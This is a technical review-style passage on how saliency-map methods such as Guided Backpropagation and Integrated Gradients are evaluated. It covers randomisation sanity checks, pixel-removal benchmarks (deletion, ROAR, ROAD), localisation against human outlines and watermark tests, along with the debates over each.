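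Adebayo and colleagues also blacked out everything except the edges in a photograph and recomputed the maps. For the guided methods, the new maps looked much like those for the full photograph. The team took this as a sign that saliency methods mostly use the edges of the image, but the result would be the same if the network itself relied mainly on edges. Only the randomisation tests can distinguish these explanations, because they change the network and keep the photograph fixed.

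### Signs and black pixels

In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, the same group (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made a broader claim than in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*: trained networks and networks with random weights produce similar explanations, both visually and by numerical measures. For Integrated Gradients on MNIST, the rank correlation stayed close to 1 throughout the cascade.

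Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note About* (2018) that the correlation was high because the analysis took absolute values and included pixels whose attribution is zero for any network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives them zero attribution in every network, trained or random.

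All these pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, and this agreement raises the correlation. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the other values are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation in a large map is

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

When half the pixels are zero, the formula gives a correlation of 0.86. Sundararajan and Taly found a value above 0.8 when they tried it with random numbers. When 80% of the pixels are zero, the formula gives 0.98, so two maps can be almost perfectly correlated even if they have only their black pixels in common.

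They then recalculated the correlation on 50 digits. These are the values once the output layer or more of the network was random:

| Pixels counted | Signs | Rank correlation with the trained network's map |
|---|---|---|
| All | Ignored | Nearly 1 |
| Only those that are not black | Ignored | About 0.4 |
| All | Kept | Falls to 0 |

The remaining 0.4 comes from multiplying by the input image. To show this, they multiplied the digit images by random numbers, without using a network, and compared pairs of the resulting maps. The average correlation was 0.424. This is a fairer baseline than pure noise, and against it the random network's map was no more similar to the trained network's map than expected by chance.

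Any two networks would have produced the high correlation on digits, so it is not evidence that Integrated Gradients ignores the network. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged the reply and reported rank correlations both with and without signs in their later paper. That is why the paper's conclusion is milder about Integrated Gradients than about Guided Backpropagation.

The reply covers only one method and one dataset, and its explanation applies less well to ordinary photographs. Few photographs have large areas that match the baseline exactly, so constant zeros can't account for much of the similarity on ImageNet. Ignoring signs can't account for all of it either, because the maps were still similar on the two visual measures, which kept the signs.

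### What a viewer can tell from the picture

Sundararajan and Taly's reply is more cautious about how similar the maps look, which matters because people look at the maps and not at the correlations. They blame absolute values for the visual similarity too, and propose showing positive and negative attributions in separate colours. In their examples, the trained network's map colours whole strokes of a digit, while in the random networks' maps the strokes break up and parts of an "8" switch from positive to negative. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how viewers would interpret these differences, and say they have not shown the maps to be trustworthy.

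Colour makes the difference visible when the two maps are side by side. But a user normally has only one map, and can't tell from an "8" with mixed colours whether the network is trained. Photographs are harder still, because the sign can vary from pixel to pixel even in a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues included signed maps in their figures and still thought an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation.

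The size of the attributions could also help show that a model's weights have been randomized. By completeness, the attributions add up to the difference between the logit for the digit and the logit for the black baseline. In the reply's examples, this sum approached zero as more layers became random. The usual display hides this change because it scales each map separately. Printing the sum next to the map, as Sundararajan and Taly did, would show it. But the sum is a less reliable warning than their examples suggest. The random weights in this experiment had a standard deviation of only 0.01, and weights that small can shrink a network's outputs by themselves. A network with larger random weights could have a large sum without having learned anything.

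A user can also run the comparison on their own network. Randomising the weights requires no training, so a map from a random copy takes no more computation than the original map. If the bird's outline appears in both maps, it is not evidence of what the network has learned.

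## Are the randomisation tests valid?

Critics of the randomisation tests mostly accept that a map explaining a network should depend on the network's weights, but they dispute what a similarity score proves. When the weights are randomised, a map can stay the same for a legitimate reason, for example because the image contains only the object, and it can change just because it is noisy.

### Tasks with something to ignore

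An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A network with random weights may also respond mainly to the digit, because everything else is black. Both maps can be correct, so their similarity is not evidence against the saliency method. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld raised this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They suspected a similar problem in ImageNet, where photographs often show a single centred object.

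They framed the problem causally. The task determines both which images the researcher uses and what the trained network learns, and both affect the map. They therefore proposed measuring the effect of training on the map for an image x over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × (S(x, Mₜ) − S(x, M′))

Here S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a network with random weights, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t. The 2018 test used only natural tasks, which are an unrepresentative choice. Yona and Greenfeld call this problem confounding, but the test already compares maps of the same image. The differences for two tasks could also cancel in the formula, so looking at each task separately is safer.

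In one experiment, researchers deleted the bottom half of randomly chosen digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. For whole digits, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

In another experiment, the researchers added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify which shape, if any, had been added, and a second learned to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

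The third task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon. The label was always the class of whichever picture belonged to a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso. A network trained on this task to 77% accuracy produced maps that highlighted only the espresso. The same network before this extra training, and one with random weights, produced maps that highlighted both pictures.

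The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation did equally well on the shape and pair tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in the randomisation test to prefer one to the other. They based this on example maps, not similarity scores.

These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores what a network has learned, but they don't establish that its maps depend on the upper layers. Training on the pairs may have led the convolutional layers to suppress baboons, in which case a method that ignores the upper layers would still show only the espresso. Yona and Greenfeld also did not compare maps for two classes within one network, because the shape map and the digit map came from two separately trained networks.

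### Why noisy maps score well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, first showed that two tests gave conflicting results for Guided Backpropagation. On three ImageNet networks, it did worse in the parameter randomisation test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. For the second test, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches in each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the other three methods in this test.

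Blurring changes edges and texture most, so this second test may favour maps that outline edges. But Binder and colleagues also found faults in the randomisation test. One is in the similarity measures. For a small window of two maps A and B, the structural similarity index contains the factor

(2 cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where the covariance measures how far the maps vary together and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have zero covariance, so the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Unless the maps tend to vary in opposite directions, no method can do better on average. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and mean squared difference.

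Suppose part of a map should stay the same after randomisation, and the rest is noise that changes completely. If one method's noise has a quarter of the variance of the stable part, the correlation between its maps before and after is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If another method's noise has four times the variance of the stable part, the correlation is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The second method seems far more sensitive to the weights only because its maps are noisier.

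A plain gradient map is the network's exact derivative, so randomising the network changes the map. But tiny fluctuations in the score can change its derivative completely, so low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation doesn't show that the original map highlights anything important. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can indicate whether randomisation affects a map but should not be used to rank methods.

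### What survives when the upper layers are random

In the cascade, the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the test. The network is f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part and g the upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, f can't respond to it, whatever the weights in g. A correct map should therefore leave that pixel blank before and after g is randomised.

Binder and colleagues illustrated this by randomising VGG-16 above its twelfth layer. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the units according to their contributions. In the maps, the outline of a fish remained visible and a lake and grass remained unimportant.

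Regions that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to remain influential after randomisation. Suppose a unit with random weights receives ten strong activations and ten weak ones, each a tenth as large. When the strong ones contribute a positive total, the weak ones' total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Binder and colleagues proved the general result for a single unit and estimated similarly low probabilities from the activations of three trained networks. Extending the result from activations to saliency maps requires a further property, which they proved for gradient times input, Shapley values and a version of LRP, but not for Guided Backpropagation.

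This argument can explain why attributions stay similar in size after the weights are randomised, but not why they keep the same signs. Suppose a cat's face activates one feature at 10 and the background activates another at 1. With trained weights of 2 and −1, they contribute 20 and −1 to the score. With random weights of −1 and 2, they contribute −10 and 2. A map of absolute values should highlight the face in both cases, but a signed map should change, because the face now counts against the class. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed identical when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16, so this argument cannot fully justify their stability.

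Skip connections are another reason maps may stay similar. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer inside a ResNet-34, the skip connection around it still carried most of the signal. The 1,000 logits stayed clearly correlated with their original values, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. This objection applies to the test that randomises each layer separately, but not to the cascading test, where the logit layer is already random after the first step.

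### Different data, different measure

Kokhlikyan and colleagues got different results for photographs and sentences, and concluded that results for images do not carry over directly to text. The size of the difference depends on the measure. They used structural similarity for images and cosine similarity for text, so those scores are not comparable. Signed rank correlation, which they used for both, fell to about zero in each case, with or without the factor (x − x′), although it varied more for text. Images and text therefore differ mainly in the visible structure of the map rather than in the signed ranking of its values.

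They also suspected that randomising the Inception network made its output less smooth, so a fixed number of steps approximated the Integrated Gradients integral less accurately. Some of the change in a map could then be numerical error, which could be reduced by using more steps or replacing the ReLUs with smooth functions.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the parameter randomisation test. Smooth MPRT reduces the advantage of noisy maps:

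1. Make 50 copies of the photograph with random noise added.
2. Average the trained network's maps over these copies.
3. Randomise the network from the lowest layer upwards, and average the maps in the same way at each step.
4. Compare the averages using structural similarity.

Similarity rose strongly for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, so they did worse than before, and barely changed for Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that this averaging removes accounts for about a tenth of the gap.

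Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into 100 bins and calculates the entropy H, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is

(H(random network) − H(trained network)) / H(trained network)

A higher score is better, on the assumption that a map should become more disordered when the network is randomised. With four bins, a trained network's map might have 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of the others, for an entropy of 0.94. If the random network's map has 25% in each, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is 0.47.

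This version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. No method was best on every network and dataset. Purely random maps scored lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still outscored Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

The new ranking has its own bias towards clean maps, because a map that already looks like noise has little room to become more disordered. This may be part of why Guided Backpropagation rose. Entropy also does not depend on where pixels are, so the score would be zero if randomisation moved all the bright pixels from a dog to the sky without changing their values.

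Hedström and colleagues also compared randomising from the top layer down with randomising from the bottom layer up. In both orders, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after one layer was randomised. Every method did better when randomisation started at the bottom, including Guided Backpropagation, whose maps had barely changed when it started at the top. The ranking of methods changed only slightly. Starting at the bottom disrupts the features that the upper layers receive, but it also makes it harder to see whether a map depends on the upper layers.

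A reliable randomisation test should give stable scores after small changes to the images or weights and different scores after large ones. On this criterion, the original test scored 0.61 out of 1, the smooth version 0.62 and the efficient version 0.65, averaged over 16 combinations of data, network and methods. These improvements are small, and a test can be consistent without measuring faithfulness.

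### Object detectors

A saliency map for an object detector can explain either an object's label or a coordinate of the box around it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. They judged by eye the maps that fully randomised detectors produced for 15 images. A map gained points if, for example, its texture had changed, and lost points if it looked like an edge drawing or contained artefacts.

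| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The SmoothGrad versions got the same scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. However, EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so "Guided Backpropagation" was just the plain gradient there, and its top score is not evidence that Guided Backpropagation works on that detector.

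The problem with Faster R-CNN was that its Guided Backpropagation maps developed a checkerboard pattern when the weights were random, which raised the structural similarity even though the pattern's centre had moved. The paper is also inconsistent about what passed. Its discussion says that all the methods pass the parameter randomisation test, but its conclusion says that only EfficientDet-D0 produces maps that pass both tests.

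The label randomisation test used an SSD detector trained on sonar images of marine debris with random labels and distorted bounding boxes. For all the saliency methods, the maps differed from those of a properly trained detector, but for some objects they differed only in intensity and texture.

### How researchers use the tests now

The original test is still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity and includes versions that randomise layers from the top or the bottom. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and uses the test only as a "complementary diagnostic tool". Its method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised.

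Other researchers treat the score as a verdict on the method. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the cascade to a classifier of crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. These are some of the rank correlations with the original maps:

| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| And the next group of blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
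| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad's correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.32 on the same images when the next group of blocks was randomised, so much of its map must depend on the trained weights in those blocks. The high values before that point could be the legitimate similarity that Binder and colleagues describe. These results cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its map comes from low-level image structure and not from what the classifier learned.

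There is also no agreed passing score. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), the rank correlation for a steering network fell to 0.44 during the cascade and ended at 0.56 with every layer random. The paper interprets this as showing that the maps depend substantially on the weights. It would be useful to compare the final figure with the correlation between the maps of two random networks. If that is also about 0.56, the trained network's map is no closer to a random network's map than the maps of two random networks are to each other.

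The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) studied a vision transformer with a built-in map. After full randomisation, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original. But the two maps' rankings of the image patches were negatively correlated, and their top tenths of patches overlapped by 10.9%, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with only positive values can easily produce this combination. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −0.5.

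*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations instead of the maps. It treats a backward pass as a distribution over paths through the network and measures the distance between the distributions for trained and randomised weights. This distance distinguished the two networks even when their maps looked alike. Similar maps therefore don't prove that a method ignored the weights, since different paths can add up to the same map, but a user who sees only the map can't see that difference.

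### The verdict on Guided Backpropagation

A failed test is a good reason not to treat the visible pattern in a map as evidence of learning, at least for the network and images tested. It does not show that the method ignores the weights in general. Chaszczewicz (2023) argues in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that such a failure shows that, on some tasks, a network's architecture alone can produce maps that look like explanations.

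Passing a randomisation test shows only that the weights affect the map. Sarpong and Commey describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient. However, passing is not necessary if the test compares absolute values or randomises only the upper layers, because a correct map can then stay much the same.

The broad 2018 claim that Guided Backpropagation's maps are independent of the weights is wrong. The correction to the original code, Yona and Greenfeld's tasks and the bottom-up experiments all show that the maps depend on what the lower layers have learned.

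The narrower objection, that Guided Backpropagation maps cannot explain why a network chose one label over another, still holds. Nie and colleagues found that the maps hardly change between classes within one trained network, so the objection does not depend on a comparison with a random network. Their account of how the method recovers the image helps explain why the maps change so little.

The good result in the blurring test is compatible with this. If a photograph shows one main object, a map that outlines it will often mark patches the network needs, even if the map would look the same for any other label.

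## Why is it so hard to measure whether a map is right?

Nobody knows which pixels a trained network uses, so there is no correct map to compare other maps with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, note that saliency methods exist only because this information is missing. Wang and colleagues describe the same gap as the problem of finding an unknown score for every pixel value from only one output.

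Axioms rule out some maps, but a map can satisfy them and still explain nothing. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that giving every pixel the same share of the score satisfies both completeness and implementation invariance. Researchers therefore compare maps with something they can observe. They remove pixels, train new networks, ask people to outline the object, or plant a feature in the images and check whether the map highlights it.

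### Removing pixels

The deletion test removes the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out an influential version for colour photographs. They divided each photograph into regions of 9 by 9 pixels, replaced the highest-ranked region with random colours, then the next, and continued until they had replaced 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. If f(xₖ) is the score after k replacements, the map's result after L replacements is the average drop:

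(1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)), for k = 0, 1, …, L

Suppose the class probability goes from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.3 as two regions are removed. The drops from the starting value are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.3. If another map ranks the same two regions in the opposite order and the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.3, the average drop is 0.23. Maps therefore score higher when they rank first the regions whose removal lowers the probability most. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order.

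Both tests feed the network images unlike any it was trained on, and the score can fall for that reason alone. Take a network with three pixels. The first contains the evidence for the label, and the other two belong to a smooth background, so they had the same brightness in every training image. The score is

2x₁ − 5 × |x₂ − x₃|

The second term was zero throughout training, so training never corrected it. For the image (1, 0.6, 0.6), the score is 2. If we black out the first pixel, the score falls to 0. If we black out the second, it falls to −1, even though the image has lost no information, because the third pixel still shows the background's brightness. The score falls because blacking out the second pixel creates an artificial edge between it and the third. A map that ranks this background pixel first would still do better on the deletion test.

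Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, but the original network could not use it because the images were too different from those it was trained on. Without retraining, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient all seemed to find important pixels, because accuracy fell quickly when the pixels they ranked highest were removed.

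Results from Samek and colleagues also suggest that unfamiliar images affect the measurement, though they tested neither Integrated Gradients nor Guided Backpropagation. They tested plain gradient maps for one scene classifier on two collections of photographs. On the collection used to train the classifier, the maps did better than a random order, at least at first. On the other collection they did worse than random, which Samek and colleagues attribute to the classifier not having learned how to behave on such images.

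### Training a new network

Hooker and colleagues proposed a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to separate lost information from unfamiliar images:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

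They repeated the training five times for each setting and included two controls that ignore the network, a random ranking and an edge detector. These are the accuracies with 90% of the pixels removed, on ImageNet and on Food-101, a collection of photographs of dishes:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% |
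| Plain gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, plain gradient | 11.1% | 8.3% |

By this measure, the three basic methods were worse than a random ranking at finding informative pixels. The paper's claim that this held at every level of removal is slightly too strong. With 10% of pixels removed on Food-101, accuracy was 80.1% for Guided Backpropagation and 80.7% for the random ranking.

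These methods also did poorly in other tests on CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the retrained network kept its accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed, for both Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Integrated Gradients did badly on ROAR, and noted that it did so despite satisfying axioms such as completeness.

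Ranking pixels by signed value probably explains part of the result. The most positive pixels come first and the most negative last, so the last 10% remaining are the most negative. In a speckled map, these often lie on the object, next to the positive ones, and can be more informative than a random 10%. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking, which discards the signs, all three methods became slightly better than random.

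Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. On Food-101, removing 90% of the pixels according to smoothed gradient maps left accuracy at 83.1%, almost the same as on intact photographs. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy maps, both did far better than any basic method. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. They could not explain why this happened or why it helped.

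### What retraining measures

ROAR avoids the artificial edge of the three-pixel example because it trains a new network, which can learn to ignore that edge. But the map was meant to explain the original network. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, either of them reveals the label, and the original network uses only the first. A correct map ranks that pixel first, so ROAR removes it. The new network then learns to use the second pixel, accuracy does not fall, and ROAR scores the correct map as worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as more pixels are removed.

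The ROAR paper's own check of the benchmark shows another reason it can disagree with the deletion test. The paper used generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, though all 16 shared a common source of noise. It fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. The paper concluded that ROAR had correctly identified the ranking as bad.

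But the best linear model for such data also gives weight to the 12 uninformative features, because they help it estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. The fitted model depended on them, so it makes sense that its accuracy fell without them, while the retrained model could predict the label from the remaining four. ROAR correctly measured how much information about the label was left in the data, but the deletion test came closer to describing what the original model used.

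### Why smooth maps win

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that the shape of the removed area can matter more than its content. They ran ROAR on photographs of 200 bird species with two random rankings, one that removed scattered pixels and another that removed a single rectangle of the same total area.

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
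| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither ranking contains any information about the network, yet the rectangle looks like an excellent explanation. A new network can estimate a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it cannot reconstruct a bird's head that is entirely missing. This may largely explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well, since they remove compact areas.

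Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several methods, including Integrated Gradients, before running the benchmark. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although some differences were small. Even without added blur, methods with smoother removal masks did better. A straight-line fit on smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

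The blur uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. Song and colleagues also prove that a map can lose all such information and still score better. In their example, an image has two pixels, the label equals the first, and the map marks one or the other depending on the model. An operation that always ranks the first pixel highest makes the map the same for every model. ROAR then always removes the pixel that determines the label, so the map gets a perfect score.

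Even so, an improvement after blurring does not by itself prove that the benchmark is wrong. In the earlier sky example, noise ten times as large hid each pixel's contribution, but the sum over the region was clear. Blurring such a map adds no information, but it averages out the noise, which makes the ranking of pixels more accurate. The random rectangle is stronger evidence against ROAR because the rectangle contained no signal.

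### The shape of the hole

Removing pixels also adds a clue to the image. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that a retrained network can detect where pixels are missing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so ROAR blanks out the side where it was. The retrained network can then tell the side from the blank area, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

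To check how much real maps reveal in this way, they turned maps of CIFAR-10 images into black-and-white masks that showed which pixels a method had selected, and trained a network on the masks alone. For Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share an edge with it and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the filled pixels by their smoothness.

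Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods, all based on Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, by removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. The correlation between the two rankings rose from −0.01 with a fixed fill colour and retraining to 0.61 with the new filling. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate a method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

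Among the versions of Integrated Gradients, ordinary SmoothGrad went from last place to first when the most important pixels were removed first. VarGrad, one of the two winners in the ROAR paper, came last. The two benchmarks thus gave opposite rankings of SmoothGrad and VarGrad, although the datasets also differed. Guided Backpropagation without averaging did badly in both removal orders.

The higher agreement does not show that ROAD measures the right thing. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map improved its ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than it improved the ROAR result. This may be because ROAD fills in removed pixels by averaging their neighbours. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have correlations of 0.82 to 0.89, so if a map selects isolated pixels, the averaging restores most of what the test removed. Only a hole several pixels wide loses much information,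 which again favours maps with broad patches.

### Agreement with human outlines

Localisation tests compare the map with a box or outline that people drew around the object. They need no altered images or retraining, but a map scores well if it marks where people would look, whether or not the network uses that region. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3. The empty space on its left is strong evidence that it is not an 8, so a correct map may mark blank background. A perfect outline of the digit would also not show which parts of it mattered.

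Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether larger networks produce better maps by this standard. They used 11 networks, including two vision transformers, and five saliency methods, including Integrated Gradients but not Guided Backpropagation. One measure was relevance rank accuracy. If the outline contains K pixels, it takes the K highest-ranked pixels in the map and reports the share that fall inside. A random map should score about the same as the share of the image that the outline covers, which makes it easy to compare the results with chance:

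| Images | Share of image inside the outline | Integrated Gradients, lowest to highest network |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 29.7% | 32.8% to 35.8% |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 20.1% to 23.5% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 1.8% to 3.2% |

Integrated Gradients scored slightly above chance on all three datasets. Larger networks gave no consistent improvement. On the pet photographs, ResNet-18 scored 34.7%, while a vision transformer with 27 times as many parameters scored 32.8%.

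Cedro and Chlebus stress the near-zero scores for collapsed lungs, where most of the networks classified the X-rays fairly well. They suggest that the networks may rely on something outside the marked area. That is possible, but the marked areas are so small that a random map would also score near zero. The best score for collapsed lungs is more than twice what a random map would get, compared with only 1.2 times for pets. Still, nearly all the highest-ranked pixels fell outside the outline, and the score doesn't show whether the network or the map is responsible.

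They also proposed a measure that takes signs into account. It averages the share of positive attribution that falls inside the outline and the share of negative attribution that falls outside it. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.495 and 0.504 in every case, close to the 0.5 of a random map, but its maps were not necessarily random. If the same share s of the positive and negative attribution falls inside the outline, the score is (s + 1 − s)/2 = 0.5, whatever s is. A map with finely mixed positive and negative values can therefore score 0.5 even if all its attribution is on the object.

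### Planting the answer

Researchers can also try to control which feature the network uses, usually by adding a watermark to the images of only one class. But even if the watermark predicts the label perfectly, the network may not use it, because the rest of the image is also informative. A map that doesn't highlight the watermark would then be correct.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) solves this by weakening the connection between the original image and the label. For example, suppose a researcher assigns new labels to X-rays by tossing a coin, then adds a watermark to each X-ray that matches its label. Nothing in the original X-rays predicts the new labels, so a network that ignores the watermark can get only about half of new images right. A network that gets 95% right must be using the watermark.

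The correct regions still have to be defined carefully. If the watermark is at the top for one class and at the bottom for the other, a network could look only at the top and treat a missing watermark there as evidence for the second class. The paper therefore counts attribution to either edge as correct. High accuracy also doesn't show which part of the watermark the network needs, since one letter might be enough.

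Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used watermarks to test Integrated Gradients and four other methods, including the deconvolutional network but not Guided Backpropagation. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help predict the label. In the third, the training images had no watermarks.

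The networks trained under the first condition used the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured the chance that a network gave a random dog a higher dog score than a random cat. This chance fell from 92% to 79% for these networks when half the test images in each class had watermarks. The networks trained under the second condition stayed at 89% on both kinds of test images.

The maps hardly reflected this difference. For all three kinds of network, the watermarked area received about twice the average attribution when a watermark was present and about the average when it was not. For Integrated Gradients, the presence of the watermark explained 64% of the variation in these scores. In a comparison of the first two conditions, whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 2%.

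They also reversed the colour encoding, so that white became 0, and trained new networks that were about as accurate. For networks trained under the first two conditions, a watermark now lowered the Integrated Gradients attribution of the area it covered. This fits the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), because in the new encoding a pale watermark brings pixels closer to the all-zero baseline.

A bright watermark in a map is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to use it as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues also argue that the maps mainly reflect the test image, largely regardless of the model. Their experiment does not fully establish this, because the watermark did affect the networks trained without watermarks. The accuracy of those networks fell from 90% to 87%, on the same measure, when half of the test images in each class had watermarks, so some attribution to the watermark was correct.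 To find out how much, one would have to remove the watermark from each image and compare the change in the logit with the attribution. The analysis also used absolute values, so it could not detect whether the watermark counted for or against the label.

### When the answer key and the deletion test disagree

Synthetic images let researchers compare other tests of a map with a direct check against the pixels known to determine the class. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, trained a small network on 8-by-8-pixel grey images in which a four-pixel shape determines the class. The table compares Integrated Gradients with a random map on two of the tasks. Overlap is the area shared by the map and the true shape divided by the total area they cover, so higher is better. For deletion, lower is better.

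| Task | Overlap, Integrated Gradients | Overlap, random | Deletion, Integrated Gradients | Deletion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape moves and rotates | 0.540 | 0.061 | 0.455 | 0.502 |
| Shape multiplies the background | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.460 | 0.547 |

On the first task, Integrated Gradients had the best overlap. On the second, it missed the shape more often than a random map did, yet its deletion score was almost the same as on the first task, and it beat the random map's deletion score by even more. Either unnatural images affected the deletion score, or the network used background pixels that the answer key counts as wrong. The network was at most 94% accurate, so it may not have learned the intended rule.

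The best-scoring map on the second task was an average over the training set, which Katakam used for every image. Its overlap was 0.337 because the shape was always in the same place, but it would be useless for explaining why two images got different labels. A method can therefore score well against a fixed answer key by learning where the answer usually is.

On more realistic rendered scenes, with a larger network, Integrated Gradients and a random map both had a deletion score of 0.479. This was one small study, but it shows that a method can be the best on one task and worse than chance on another without the deletion test detecting the difference.

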